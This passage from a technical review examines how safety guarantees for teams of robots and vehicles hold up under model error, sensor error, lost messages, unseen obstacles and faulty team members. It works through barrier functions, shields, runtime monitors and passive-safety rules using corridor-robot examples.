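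*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses an existing tool for ReLU networks to check barrier functions for a satellite approaching another in orbit, a system with six state variables. A barrier function with two layers of eight units took 50 seconds to verify, and one with four such layers took 253 seconds. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, the tool returned no result within two hours. It rejected an even larger network in six seconds, because a single counterexample is enough to show that a barrier function is invalid.

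### The size of a team's state space

These are all single systems, whereas eight agents with four state variables each have 32 variables in total. Dividing the range of each variable into ten would produce 10³² cells, and a computer checking a billion cells per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ years to check them all. Splitting only the difficult regions greatly reduces the work, but the worst-case work still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

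A decentralised barrier function can still be hard to verify because it may depend on many variables. If an agent has seven neighbours within range, for example, its barrier function depends on the states of all eight agents. Using relative positions removes a few of these variables. A network that accepts any number of neighbours also needs a check for every number that can occur.

### Verifying one agent at a time

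Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, limit how many neighbours each agent takes into account and verify a separate condition for each agent. The certificate also covers reaching a goal, but its safety part requires, for agent i,

dh_i/dt ≥ μ_ii·h_i + the sum of μ_ij·h_j over its current neighbours j,

where no μ_ij with j ≠ i is negative. The coefficient μ_ii may be negative and then plays the same role as −α in the ordinary barrier condition.

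This protects the whole team. Suppose all the h values start non-negative and h_i is the first to fall to zero. At that moment its own term is zero and its neighbours' terms are zero or positive, so dh_i/dt ≥ 0 and h_i can't fall further. Inside the protected set, the neighbours' terms make the condition at least as strict as it would be without them. Splitting one large query about the team into small queries about individual agents reduces the computation.

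Training and verification alternate. When the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, the program adds that state and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier finds no more violations or after 100 rounds. If it ends with no violations, this establishes the conditions for the model that the verifier checks, which a low loss does not do.

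That model is itself a neural network, trained to approximate the agents' motion in discrete time steps of length T. Zhou and colleagues therefore require each safety condition to hold with an extra margin of

½T(L_h·L_x + L_dh)·M + L_h·ε.

The first term covers the effect of time steps. L_h, L_x and L_dh are bounds on how steeply the barrier function, the dynamics and dh/dt can vary, and M is the highest rate at which the state can change. The second term covers the approximation error ε, which is measured as the largest error at the points of a grid. The proof therefore still relies on sampling, which it was meant to replace, and the error may be larger between the grid points.

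The experiments were in simulation only, with four robots in formation and with platoons of cars. For a platoon with three following cars, training and verification took about 37 minutes. With six it took two hours, and with 30 or 300 it didn't finish. The certificate for three cars was instead reused in the platoons of 30 and 300, without further training or verification.

The theorem offered in support of this step does not justify extending the guarantee to a larger system. It requires matching every agent in the new system to a different agent in the verified one, so the new system can't have more agents. As written, it can extend a guarantee from 300 cars to three, but not from three to 300.

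The gap looks repairable for safety. If each car's condition involves only a few nearby cars, and each local arrangement in the long platoon also occurs in the short one, the verified conditions hold for every car and the argument above applies. Brorholt and colleagues used copies of one shield for nine cars in much the same way. Convergence to the goal is harder to transfer because it depends on a stability property of the coefficients for the whole team, which a larger team can lack even when a small one has it.

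### Checking only what lies ahead

Henzinger and colleagues avoid checking the full state space by checking the certificate while the system runs. If a function's slope is at most L and the required precision is c, a grid over d variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, needs about (L/c)^d points, whereas a grid along one trajectory needs about L/c. With L/c = 10 and 32 variables, the number of points falls from about 10³² to about ten. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because the trajectory isn't known in advance and the monitor has to check a region around it, which still has 32 dimensions.

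At each step, the monitor uses the limits on the control inputs to predict a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. This doesn't require knowledge of the policy. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for the boundary where the barrier function B equals zero. B is a ReLU network, so it is linear wherever the on-off pattern of its units stays the same. The monitor verifies the barrier condition in the linear piece where it found the boundary, then moves on to adjoining pieces whose patterns differ in one unit. If a check fails, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a fail-safe such as a backup controller.

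If the monitor's check passes, the certificate's conditions are guaranteed along the actual trajectory only up to a chosen horizon, such as the time a vehicle needs to stop. The guarantee requires that the predicted region contain the actual motion, which it might not if the dynamics model is wrong, and that each check finish before the next observation. The monitor checks two observation intervals beyond the horizon to allow for its computing time.

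In the satellite simulation, the checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, for horizons of up to 20 seconds and a control interval of 100 milliseconds. This average is well below the control interval, but the theorem requires every check to finish in time, and some checks could take much longer than the average. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the work may increase near the boundary of the certified set, where a late answer would matter most.

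The full verification hadn't settled the eight-layer network in two hours, but the monitor found violations in it. For the largest network, which the full verification had already rejected, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a horizon of four seconds and in 181 with a horizon of 20 seconds. A longer horizon gives earlier warnings, but also more warnings about states that the satellite would never have reached.

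Approval at one step doesn't guarantee approval at the next, so the monitor lacks recursive feasibility. When it raises a warning, safety depends on the fail-safe, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may not have enough time to work if the system is already close to the boundary. A backup filter such as that of Xu and colleagues avoids this problem by always keeping full braking available.

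## Errors in the model of the agents' motion

Suppose the brakes of the two robots in the narrow corridor deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² in the filter's model. From 2 m/s, each robot now needs 1.25 m to stop, so the pair needs 2.5 m. The filter still lets them drive on until the gap is 2 m. Both then brake as hard as they can, but they collide after travelling 1 m each, still moving at √(2² − 2 × 1.6 × 1), or about 0.9 m/s. They collide despite a valid proof because the proof assumes stronger brakes than the robots have.

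If engineers know how large an error in the motion model can be, they can calculate how much of the guarantee still holds, or make the filter more cautious to compensate.

### How far a bounded error can carry the agents

A barrier-function filter ensures that dh/dt ≥ −αh in its model. Suppose that h can really fall faster than the model predicts, but by at most d. The filter then achieves only

dh/dt ≥ −αh − d.

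To see what this still guarantees, let k = h + d/α. Since d/α is constant, k changes at the same rate as h, and −αh − d equals −αk. So

dk/dt ≥ −αk,

which is the ordinary barrier condition for k. If h starts non-negative, so does k, and the earlier proof shows that k stays non-negative. Therefore

h(t) ≥ −d/α.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) study input-to-state safety in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. A set is input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set is invariant, where the amount of enlargement depends on the size of the disturbance. The agents may therefore leave the protected set, but only by a limited amount that doesn't grow with time.

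For example, suppose d is 0.1 m/s, α is 1 per second, and h is the gap minus a safety margin of 0.05 m. The robots touch when h reaches −0.05 m, and the bound allows h to fall to −0.1 m, so the margin doesn't rule out contact. In the worst case, robots that start at h = 0 touch after about 0.7 seconds. A margin of 0.1 m would be enough to prevent this.

Raising α to 2 would also halve the intrusion, to 0.05 m. But, as with the high-order barrier, the required braking grows with both α and the closing speed, so robots with limited brakes can use a larger α only if they drive more slowly. Such robots therefore need either a wider margin or a lower speed to compensate for the error.

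The bound also requires that the filter can still satisfy its condition outside the original set. When h is negative, the condition requires h to increase, so the robots must back away from each other. Because the corridor robots can't reverse, the d/α bound doesn't apply to them. They need a barrier function that assumes the weaker brakes, h = g − (v₁² + v₂²)/3.2, where g is the gap. With this function, full braking starts at a gap of 2.5 m.

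The error must stay below d outside the set as well. Kolathaya and Ames show what can happen otherwise with the system dx/dt = −x + x²u, which has to keep x at or below 2. The action u = 0 is safe because x shrinks towards zero. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the action, x rises from 2 without limit. The disturbance moves x at a rate of x², so no constant d bounds its effect as x grows. Their repaired controller uses u = −x², which pushes back harder where the disturbance has more effect. With a disturbance of at most 1, x then never exceeds 2.25.

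Even a correct derivation gives a reliable guarantee only if d is a true upper bound on the error. Errors may be larger than any measured in a week of tests if the floor is wet or the brakes are worn the following week. A physical limit, such as the greatest force a motor can produce, is a better basis for d. Kolathaya and Ames describe earlier experiments in which small sensing errors caused vehicles to leave narrow lanes and delays caused flying robots to collide. Engineers usually added a buffer but had no method for calculating how large it had to be.

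### Making the filter allow for the error

A robust barrier condition builds the error into the filter. Instead of accepting a larger set, the filter requires that

modelled dh/dt + αh ≥ d.

The real rate of change of h can be lower than the modelled one by at most d, so h still satisfies the ordinary condition and the original set stays invariant. For the velocity-controlled robots with α = 2 per second and a gap of 1.5 m, an error of 0.1 m/s lowers the permitted closing speed from 3 to 2.9 m/s.

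At h = 0 the filter must find an action that moves the agents apart at a rate of at least d, so standing still is no longer enough. Two robots in open space can do this, but a robot between two neighbours may not be able to. Allowing for model error can therefore make the filter's program unsolvable in crowded places where it had a solution before.

A worst-case d also makes the filter slow even where the model is accurate. Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, estimate the error from observed behaviour instead. Their robot crosses an area with 3 to 12 other agents whose goals it doesn't know. About half of these agents head for their goals without avoiding collisions, and the rest avoid them to varying degrees.

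The robot measures the error between each agent's observed motion and the model's prediction. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, uses these errors to estimate the next one. Its settings come from earlier simulated interactions. At each step, it produces a region that should contain the error with probability 1 − δ. The filter encloses this region in a box and looks for an action that satisfies the barrier condition for every error in the box. Cheng and colleagues show how to write this search as an ordinary quadratic program.

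With δ = 0.05, the robot collided in 1.5% of 1,000 simulated trials, compared with 15.0% for the same barrier without the learned uncertainty. The average clearance in trials without a collision was almost the same for both filters, so the improvement didn't come from keeping the robot farther away from everything.

The paper's theorem states that safety holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, but its proof only bounds the chance of an error outside the box at a single step, so it doesn't establish 95% safety for a whole trial at δ = 0.05. If errors were independent, the chance that every error stayed in its box for 100 steps would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An error outside the box usually does no harm, which would explain why the measured result is so much better.

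It also assumes that the robot observes every agent's current state perfectly and can accelerate in any direction relative to the others. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of Gaussian errors is strong. It doesn't fit a pedestrian who will pass on either the left or the right, because a Gaussian has a single peak, which may lie between the two paths.

### Errors in measurement

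Even with perfect equations of motion, a filter can calculate the wrong action from a wrong measurement. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) explains that the barrier condition must hold at the true state, but the filter has only an estimate of it.

Suppose the corridor robots can brake at their full 2 m/s², but their sensors may overstate the gap by 0.1 m and understate each speed by 0.1 m/s. At a measured speed of 2 m/s, each robot may be driving at 2.1 m/s. The pair then needs about 2.2 m to stop, so the filter must start braking at a measured gap of about 2.3 m.

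*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposed measurement-robust barrier functions, which generalise this calculation. They require one action that is safe in every state consistent with the measurement. In the corridor, braking is safe in all of these states. Finding such an action is harder when different states call for different actions. If a drone's measurement doesn't show whether an obstacle is slightly to the left or right of its path, neither swerve is certain to be safe, so the drone has to slow down early enough to stop.

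Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined the method with backup manoeuvres in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* to make sure that such an action exists. They demonstrated it in simulation and on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also accounts for limited actions. Its filter predicts the backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and subtracts an error bound from h at each predicted moment. If the result stays non-negative and the predicted end state passes a similar check, the true state lies in the invariant set and at least one safe action exists.

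*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that measurement-robust barriers need a known bound on the measurement error. The manufacturer of a distance sensor may supply this bound, but for a neural network that estimates positions from camera images, it usually has to come from tests, and the error on one badly misread image can exceed it.

### Old and lost messages

In a team, an agent often knows its neighbours' states only from their messages. Xu and colleagues assume that these messages arrive without delay, and their filter requires a clearance of 10 cm between vehicles. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 cm in 7 milliseconds, so a position report older than that is wrong by more than the clearance unless the receiver corrects for the car's motion.

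The correction can allow for everything the neighbour may have done since its last message. Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, apply this to simulated pursuers that chase evaders and must stay at least 0.5 m apart. Each pursuer assumes that its neighbour has kept a constant velocity. If the neighbour can accelerate at up to u_max in any direction, then after τ seconds it must be within

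r = ½·u_max·τ²

of the predicted position. The filter keeps the pursuer at least 0.5 m outside this sphere, which shrinks to a point when a new message arrives.

With an acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s², the sphere's radius is under 1 cm after 0.1 seconds, 0.75 m after one second and 18.75 m after five. After 1.3 seconds, its surface expands at 2 m/s, the pursuers' top speed, and a pursuer next to a sphere with a fixed centre can no longer escape it. The filter may have no solution long before the neighbour could actually reach every point in the sphere.

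Pursuers therefore transmit before their neighbours have this difficulty. Each pursuer estimates a risk score from its distance to the neighbour, their approach to each other, and the size of the sphere that the neighbour must be using for it. It sends a message when the score reaches 0.4, or after five seconds at the latest. At a distance of 1 m, closeness alone triggers a message at every step.

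Book and Bradley prove that pursuers never come too close if messages never become older than a fixed limit and the filter's optimization program always has a solution. The proof also assumes that a condition on closing speed holds whenever a message arrives. This condition can fail when a message shows that a neighbour has turned towards the receiver. The communication rule makes these assumptions more plausible but does not guarantee them.

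In 100 trials of each of three scenarios, with 8, 12 and 16 pursuers, no pursuers collided under any of the communication rules. The new rule used 64% fewer messages than reporting once per second. Without communication, there were 10, 80 and 100 collisions respectively, but Book and Bradley also switched off the safety filter in those runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the growing sphere contributes. Measuring that would require a run in which the filter uses old messages without allowing for their age.

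The simulated network also delivers every message. If one were lost, the sender would underestimate the neighbour's uncertainty and might wait too long before sending another. With random losses, no fixed limit on the age of messages is guaranteed. If a robot sends ten messages per second to each neighbour and the network loses 10% of them independently, five consecutive losses occur on a given link about once every three hours. Twenty robots have 380 one-way links, so this happens somewhere in the team about every half minute.

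When data is lost at random, a safety guarantee has to be probabilistic. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) includes the delay and the loss rates in the barrier certificate, which gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) treats delay and loss together for systems with polynomial equations of motion, whereas most earlier safety work considered only one of the two. Both papers concern the links between a controller and the system it controls, so their methods would have to be extended to many links to cover a team of agents.

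### The time between control steps

The calculus proof requires the barrier condition to hold at every moment, but a filter checks it at intervals and holds each action until the next check. If α is large, this can cause a collision even with a perfect model. With α = 15 per second and a gap of 0.2 m, the condition permits a closing speed of 3 m/s. At that speed, the robots would close 0.3 m in a control period of 0.1 s, which is more than the gap between them.

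*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses input-to-state safety. The difference between the action the robot holds and the one it would take if the filter ran continuously acts as a disturbance, and a shorter control period reduces this difference.

Gadipudi and colleagues avoid this loss for agents whose velocity the controller sets directly. They prove the d/α bound in discrete time, with their policy's imitation error in place of d. The proof requires α times the control period to be less than one. For agents with acceleration control, the bound has an extra term that grows with the control period. At their period of 0.05 s, this term can take up most of the safety margin, so they rely on tests for those agents.

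The allowances for different errors add up. If the corridor robots may brake at only 1.6 m/s², their measurements may have the errors described above, and the control period is 0.1 s, the filter can let them hold a measured speed of 2 m/s only while the measured gap is at least 3.3 m. The minimum gap in the ideal model was 2 m.

### Shields built on a learned model

Shields depend on their models in the same way, and some also learn the model. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) computes the dynamic shields mentioned earlier without being given the equations of motion. Its method first trains a neural network, called a world model, to predict the next state. Each shield then uses these predictions to look a fixed number of steps ahead.

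The safety proof treats the network's predictions as the true dynamics. Xiao and colleagues state that errors that build up over several predictions are outside the scope of their discussion and could impair the guarantee. In the abstract they claim formal safety guarantees "with high probability", but they don't derive a probability in the proof.

Small errors can build up quickly. A model that overestimates a robot's braking by 0.4 m/s², as in the corridor, mispredicts its position by 2 mm after 0.1 s and by 20 cm after one second. Accurate next-step predictions during training are therefore weak evidence that predictions ten steps ahead will be accurate. A network that predicts only one next state is also insufficient for a shield's proof, which must cover every next state that could occur.

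When the dynamics were known, agents using dynamic shields had no collisions in the reported continuous-space tests with 4, 8 and 12 agents. For tests with a world model trained on 300,000 simulated runs, Xiao and colleagues report only that the safety rate stayed above 90% with up to eight agents. They measure this rate per time step, so even a 95% rate would mean a collision in one step out of twenty. Agents trained with penalties alone did worse as the team grew.

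Xiao and colleagues also removed the agents' brake action for that experiment, so the fall from no collisions to a safety rate above 90% may not be entirely due to the learned model. To restore a guarantee, the shield would have to account for every state within some distance of each prediction. That distance would need a justified bound, just as d does.

### Detecting a false model during operation

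Engineers can also check the model while the system runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer that turns a proved model into run-time checks and a proof that those checks are correct.

A controller monitor works as a safety filter by blocking any action that the verified controller wouldn't allow and switching to a safe fallback. A model monitor compares successive measurements and raises an alarm if the state has changed in a way that the model doesn't allow. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues lacks this check, so it would not detect weak brakes.

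According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fulton and Platzer (2018) applied both monitors to reinforcement learning. Engineers write a controller as a list of options, each with a condition under which it is safe, and prove the whole model safe. The learning agent may then choose any option whose condition holds. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on this framework, gives the example of a train that can brake or accelerate, where the monitor allows the train to accelerate only if the condition for accelerating holds.

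In the corridor, a model monitor could detect the weak brakes within one control step. Full braking for 0.1 s should reduce each robot's speed by 0.2 m/s, but reduces it by only 0.16 m/s. The monitor needs speed measurements accurate enough to show this difference of 0.04 m/s. If its alarm threshold is set higher to avoid false alarms, it will detect the weak brakes later.

### What the system can promise after an alarm

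A controller alarm leaves the guarantee intact because the unsafe action never takes effect. A model alarm is more serious. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a monitor detects a model violation only through its physical effects. The alarm therefore comes too late for the fallback, which would have had to intervene when the violation began.

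Whether the alarm helps the corridor robots depends on when they first brake. If they first brake at a gap of 2 m, the alarm comes 0.1 s later, when they are 1.6 m apart and each still moving at 1.84 m/s. With their real brakes they need 2.1 m to stop, so no fallback can prevent the collision. If they instead briefly test full braking at a gap of 3 m, the alarm comes with 2.6 m left, which is enough. A monitor is therefore useful only if the robots keep a reserve of distance and test their brakes while they still have room to stop.

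In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the controller computes a fallback plan alongside its normal plan at every step, in case of a fault in perception. Both plans begin with the same action, so if the monitor detects a fault at the next step, the robot can switch to the fallback plan and follow it to a set of states where it can recover. The guarantee holds only if the monitor hasn't missed an earlier fault, because a missed fault would mean the plan started from a wrong estimate of the state.

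A fallback also must not depend on the part of the model that has just failed. Braking is a good response to a faulty camera, for example, but not to faulty brakes. In a team, a robot whose alarm goes off must warn the others, because their filters still model it as braking at 2 m/s².

Once the robots detect that their braking has dropped from 2 to 1.6 m/s², they can switch to a model that uses the lower figure. If their current state lies in the certified set for that model, the guarantee holds again as long as the brakes get no worse. Brakes that have already weakened may well weaken further, so the engineers need a reason to believe that braking will not fall below 1.6 m/s².

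## Obstacles and agents that the filter does not know about

Suppose someone leaves a crate in the narrow corridor. A robot drives towards it at 2 m/s, and the only constraint in the robot's filter is to keep clear of the other robot, 30 m away. That constraint holds, so the filter passes every action until the robot hits the crate. Requiring a gap of 5 m between the robots instead of 10 cm would make no difference, because the filter doesn't use the crate's position.

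Errors from unknown objects are harder to repair than those in the previous section, because an unknown object has no barrier function to which a margin could be added. When a sensor overstates a gap by 0.1 m, the filter still has the right constraint, and a 0.1 m margin corrects the wrong number in it. The filter's records also contain no warning of an unknown object, because they show every constraint satisfied until the crash.

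Garg and colleagues name uncooperative agents and partial observability among the particular difficulties of multi-agent systems. In practice there are four cases, which need different repairs:

- The map is out of date. A filter that takes its obstacles from a stored map has no constraint for a crate that arrived later.
- The sensors don't report the object. It may be hidden behind a corner, or the detection software may miss it in plain view. A filter can keep out of a region that it has marked as hidden, but a region with a missed object in it looks clear.
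- An agent appears too close to avoid, for example by coming out of a side door 1 m ahead. The filter then has the right constraint, but the joint state is already outside the invariant set.
- An agent is in full view but doesn't run the filter. The constraint exists, and the proof wrongly assumes that the agent will do its part to satisfy it.

### How far ahead a robot has to detect things

At 2 m/s, a corridor robot covers up to 0.2 m before its next decision and another 1 m while braking. It must therefore detect a static object at least 1.2 m ahead.

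If the object is another robot that never brakes, no distance is enough to prevent a collision. The first robot can stop with 100 m to spare, but it can't reverse, so the other robot eventually drives into it. A guarantee against all collisions is impossible in this case, and researchers have proposed weaker guarantees that a single robot can meet.

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) prove passive safety and passive friendly safety, among other safety properties. Passive safety means that the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens, so a moving obstacle may run into the robot, but the robot never runs into anything. The proof assumes an upper bound on the obstacle's speed. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to stop, which adds assumptions about the obstacle's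 braking and reaction time.

The table applies these definitions to a corridor robot driving at 2 m/s.

| Goal | Assumption about the other object | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | It is static | 1.2 m |
| No collision | It approaches at 2 m/s and runs the same filter | 2.4 m |
| At rest before contact | It moves at up to 2 m/s | 3.4 m |
| At rest, with room for the other to stop | It also reacts within 0.5 s and can brake at 2 m/s² | 5.4 m |
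| No collision | It never brakes | None is enough |

Passive safety requires a distance of 3.4 m. The robot needs 1.1 seconds to stop, including one control period, and in that time it covers 1.2 m and the other robot covers up to 2.2 m. The friendly version adds 1 m for the other robot's reaction and 1 m for its braking.

Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover, with symbols in place of numbers, so their proofs hold for any top speed, braking rate or reaction time. They also allowed for bounded errors in sensing and control. Because a robot that never moves would satisfy all these safety rules, they proved separately that a safe robot can still reach waypoints and cross intersections.

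### Objections to the weaker rules

If every agent is passively safe, no collisions happen, because a collision requires at least one moving agent. The guarantee is weaker only when some agents don't follow the rule, and even then the rule reduces the damage. Two robots that meet head-on at 2 m/s each have a closing speed of 4 m/s. If one has already stopped, the closing speed is 2 m/s and the impact has a quarter of the energy.

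Mitsch and colleagues object that passive safety lets a robot "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". For example, a robot may stop just beyond a blind bend, where a forklift driver can't avoid it. The friendly version prevents this if the forklift's brakes are as strong as assumed and the driver uses them. A third version, passive orientation safety, makes the robot responsible only for the areas its sensors cover. A robot that senses only its front and sides therefore doesn't violate the rule if it is hit from behind. None of these rules works for the air taxis in the earlier sections, because they can't stop in flight.

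Other rules define safety by fault. Responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed for driverless cars in 2017, specifies what each vehicle must do so that it doesn't cause a collision. A vehicle that follows another must keep a distance of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

Here v is the rear vehicle's speed, ρ its reaction time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b the minimum braking it will apply. For the vehicle in front, w is its speed and c the hardest braking expected of it. Further rules cover cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. A vehicle must also avoid a crash that someone else has caused, if it can do so without causing another.

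For two corridor robots driving one behind the other at 2 m/s, with ρ = 0.1 s and all three rates at 2 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of 0.42 m. If the front robot hits the crate and stops instantly, the robot behind needs 1.42 m to avoid hitting it. It crashes despite following the rule, because the rule relies on the front robot never slowing down faster than its brakes allow.

The result therefore depends on what counts as reasonable behaviour. If c is too small, the rule permits crashes, and if it is very large, vehicles must leave gaps that waste much of the road. People can also be hurt in collisions that their own vehicle did not cause. If a learning agent's reward penalises only the collisions it causes, the reward does not train it to avoid situations in which someone else will be at fault.

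Fault-based rules don't solve the problem of missed objects either. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019), a robot must sense and predict its surroundings correctly out to a sufficient distance, and it must respond correctly to those predictions. The guarantee covers only the response, so it doesn't apply to a pedestrian missing from the predictions.

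### Staying in space that the sensors have cleared

The usual way to handle an outdated map or a blind corner is to treat all unseen space as occupied, so a robot may enter a region only after its sensors have shown it to be free.

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, build a filter on this principle. A planner proposes a path, which may lead into unseen space. The filter then does the following at each update:

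1. It simulates the robot following the proposed path up to a switching time and carrying out a backup manoeuvre from then on.
2. It checks that the whole simulated path stays in space the sensors have cleared and ends in a set of states where the backup controller can keep the robot safe forever.
3. Among the switching times that pass, it chooses the latest and commits the robot to that path.
4. If none passes, the robot continues on the path it committed to earlier.

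For a corridor robot moving at 2 m/s with a camera range of 3 m, the latest switching time is one second, because the robot covers 2 m at full speed and another 1 m while braking. A tenth of a second later, the camera has cleared another 0.2 m and the robot can commit to a new path, so in an empty corridor it never needs to brake. If a crate comes into view or the camera stops working, the robot follows its last committed path and stops inside the cleared space.

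The short proof relies on the fact that the robot always has a committed path that is safe for all future time and replaces it only with another such path. In simulations, the method was roughly three to ten times faster than model predictive control, which optimises a sequence of future actions. Agrawal and colleagues also flew quadrotors through an unknown environment while the system mapped the obstacles and filtered a human pilot's commands.

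The proof assumes that any region the sensors report as free is free, and that later measurements never contradict an earlier report. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) similarly assumes that sensors work perfectly within their range. It considers only static surroundings and leaves sensor errors to future work. Under these assumptions, the proof covers a crate hidden behind a corner but not one that the detection software misses. Engineers can log whenever a region reported as free turns out to be occupied, which proves that an assumption was false, but by then the robot may be too close to stop.

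### When the others can move

If obstacles can move, their speed must be bounded, and the cleared space shrinks accordingly. Agrawal and colleagues describe a drone that traces the edge of a wildfire. The drone's cameras show only part of the edge, but the fire's maximum rate of spread is known. If the drone can fly faster than that, flying directly away from the fire is a valid backup manoeuvre.

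The corridor robot has no such escape. Its camera has a range of 3 m, and an unseen robot just beyond that may be approaching at 2 m/s. After one second, only the nearest metre is certain to be free, and after 1.5 seconds no space is certain to be free. The robot has nowhere to wait indefinitely without risk of being hit, so the backup set that the proof requires doesn't exist. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that some robots and environments have no suitable backup. Passive safety may then be the strongest guarantee available.

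These bounds make robots slow wherever they cannot see far ahead. Suppose a corridor robot can see only 1 m ahead at a corner. If only static objects can be hidden there, it can drive at up to about 1.8 m/s. If a robot running the same filter could be coming the other way, the limit is about 1.2 m/s for each. If the hidden robot could be driving at 2 m/s without braking, the first robot can stop before contact only if it drives at no more than about 0.6 m/s.

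Worst-case bounds quickly become impractical in city traffic. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.4 seconds and 17.5 m to stop, including a control period of 0.1 s. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.6 m in that time. To be certain of stopping first, the car would have to slow down for almost anyone on the pavement beside it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can give narrower bounds from recorded paths, but these hold only with a stated probability.

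The choice of filter also affects how much of the robot's motion is lost. Model predictive shielding checks only whether the backup manoeuvre would work after the next control step. If an obstacle is moving, stopping now may leave the robot in its way, whereas driving on for three seconds and then stopping would be safe. The gatekeeper filter also considers switching to the backup manoeuvre later. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the proposed action unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

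Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, show how to bound this loss during operation. If every second away from the proposed path counts as one point, the loss is at most the time between the switch to the backup and the end of the planning period. For example, if the plan lasts three seconds and the robot switches after one, no other safe plan of the same kind could reduce the deviation by more than two seconds. They applied the filter to aircraft flying in formation around obstacles and weapons engagement zones, and found nearly optimal paths in 1% of the time that a general-purpose optimiser needed. The loss is measured relative to the sensor information that the robot has, so a robot with poor sensors may have a small loss and still move slowly.

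### Shields with an incomplete view

A shield can handle hidden agents if it tracks every joint state that is consistent with the observations so far and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. The row of six cells from the section on shields illustrates the drawback of this approach.

Suppose an agent in cell 5 can observe only cells 4 and 6, and both are empty. If it moves left, it could collide in cell 4 with an unseen agent moving right from cell 3, so the shield must block the move. If there is an agent in cell 3 with the same limited view, its shield blocks it too, and neither agent can advance.

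Suppose a message reported the other agent in cell 1 one step ago. The agent can be no further than cell 2 now and cell 3 after the next step, so the move to cell 4 is safe. Without further messages, the range of possible positions grows by one cell per step, like the sphere around a pursuer that has stopped transmitting.

Tracking sets of possible states also makes the shield harder to compute. Two agents in six cells have 36 joint states, but 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible sets of joint states. Only a small fraction of these sets can occur in practice, but the number still grows quickly with the size of the map. The later method of Melcer, Amato and Tripakis splits a shield between agents that observe different things, but the guarantee still does not cover an agent missing from the central shield's model.

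The probabilistic shield of Könighofer and colleagues requires a model of how the other agents behave, which they suggest deriving from expert knowledge or observations. For each place where another agent chooses its next task, the model lists the probability of each choice. These probabilities depend on that agent's position but not on the protected agent's. The model therefore can't describe an agent that yields to the protected agent or chases it, and they leave cooperative and truly hostile behaviour outside the scope of their paper. If the model assigns a turn zero probability because nobody ever observed it, the shield doesn't guard against that turn.

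### Faulty and hostile team members

A robot on the team can also break the team's assumptions if its filter crashes, its brakes fail or an attacker takes control of it. This can undermine the safety guarantees of robots beyond its immediate neighbours. In the platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, each car's shield relies on the car behind not hitting it, so one car without a working shield undermines the guarantees of all the controlled cars ahead of it.

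A cautious robot can satisfy the whole constraint itself instead of relying on its neighbour to share it. The two velocity-controlled robots from earlier, with α = 2 per second, may approach each other at a combined speed of 2d metres per second when the gap is d metres. With an even split and a gap of 1.5 m, each may drive at 1.5 m/s. If robot 1 assumes that robot 2 may approach at 2 m/s regardless of the gap, robot 1 may drive at only 1 m/s. At a gap of 0.5 m it must back away at 1 m/s, which requires free space behind it. In a crowd, another robot may occupy that space, and then the constraints conflict.

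If all robots treated each other this way, no two of them could approach within 1 m, even if none was faulty. A more practical approach is for robots to cooperate by default and treat a neighbour as an obstacle once it moves in a way its filter would not allow. The robots then need enough spare distance to avoid a collision before they detect such motion, as they did for weak brakes.

A hostile robot can also report a false position. If several robots independently measure the same distance, they can use the median. With five reports, of which at most two are false, the median always falls within the range of the honest reports. This protects the measurement as long as the assumed limit on false reports is correct, but it doesn't stop a hostile robot from ramming its neighbours.

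### Traffic in which every car cooperates

The filter of Xu and colleagues relies on every vehicle cooperating and on new arrivals not making a collision unavoidable. In their tests with random traffic, the simulator ensured the second condition by placing new vehicles only where collisions could still be avoided.

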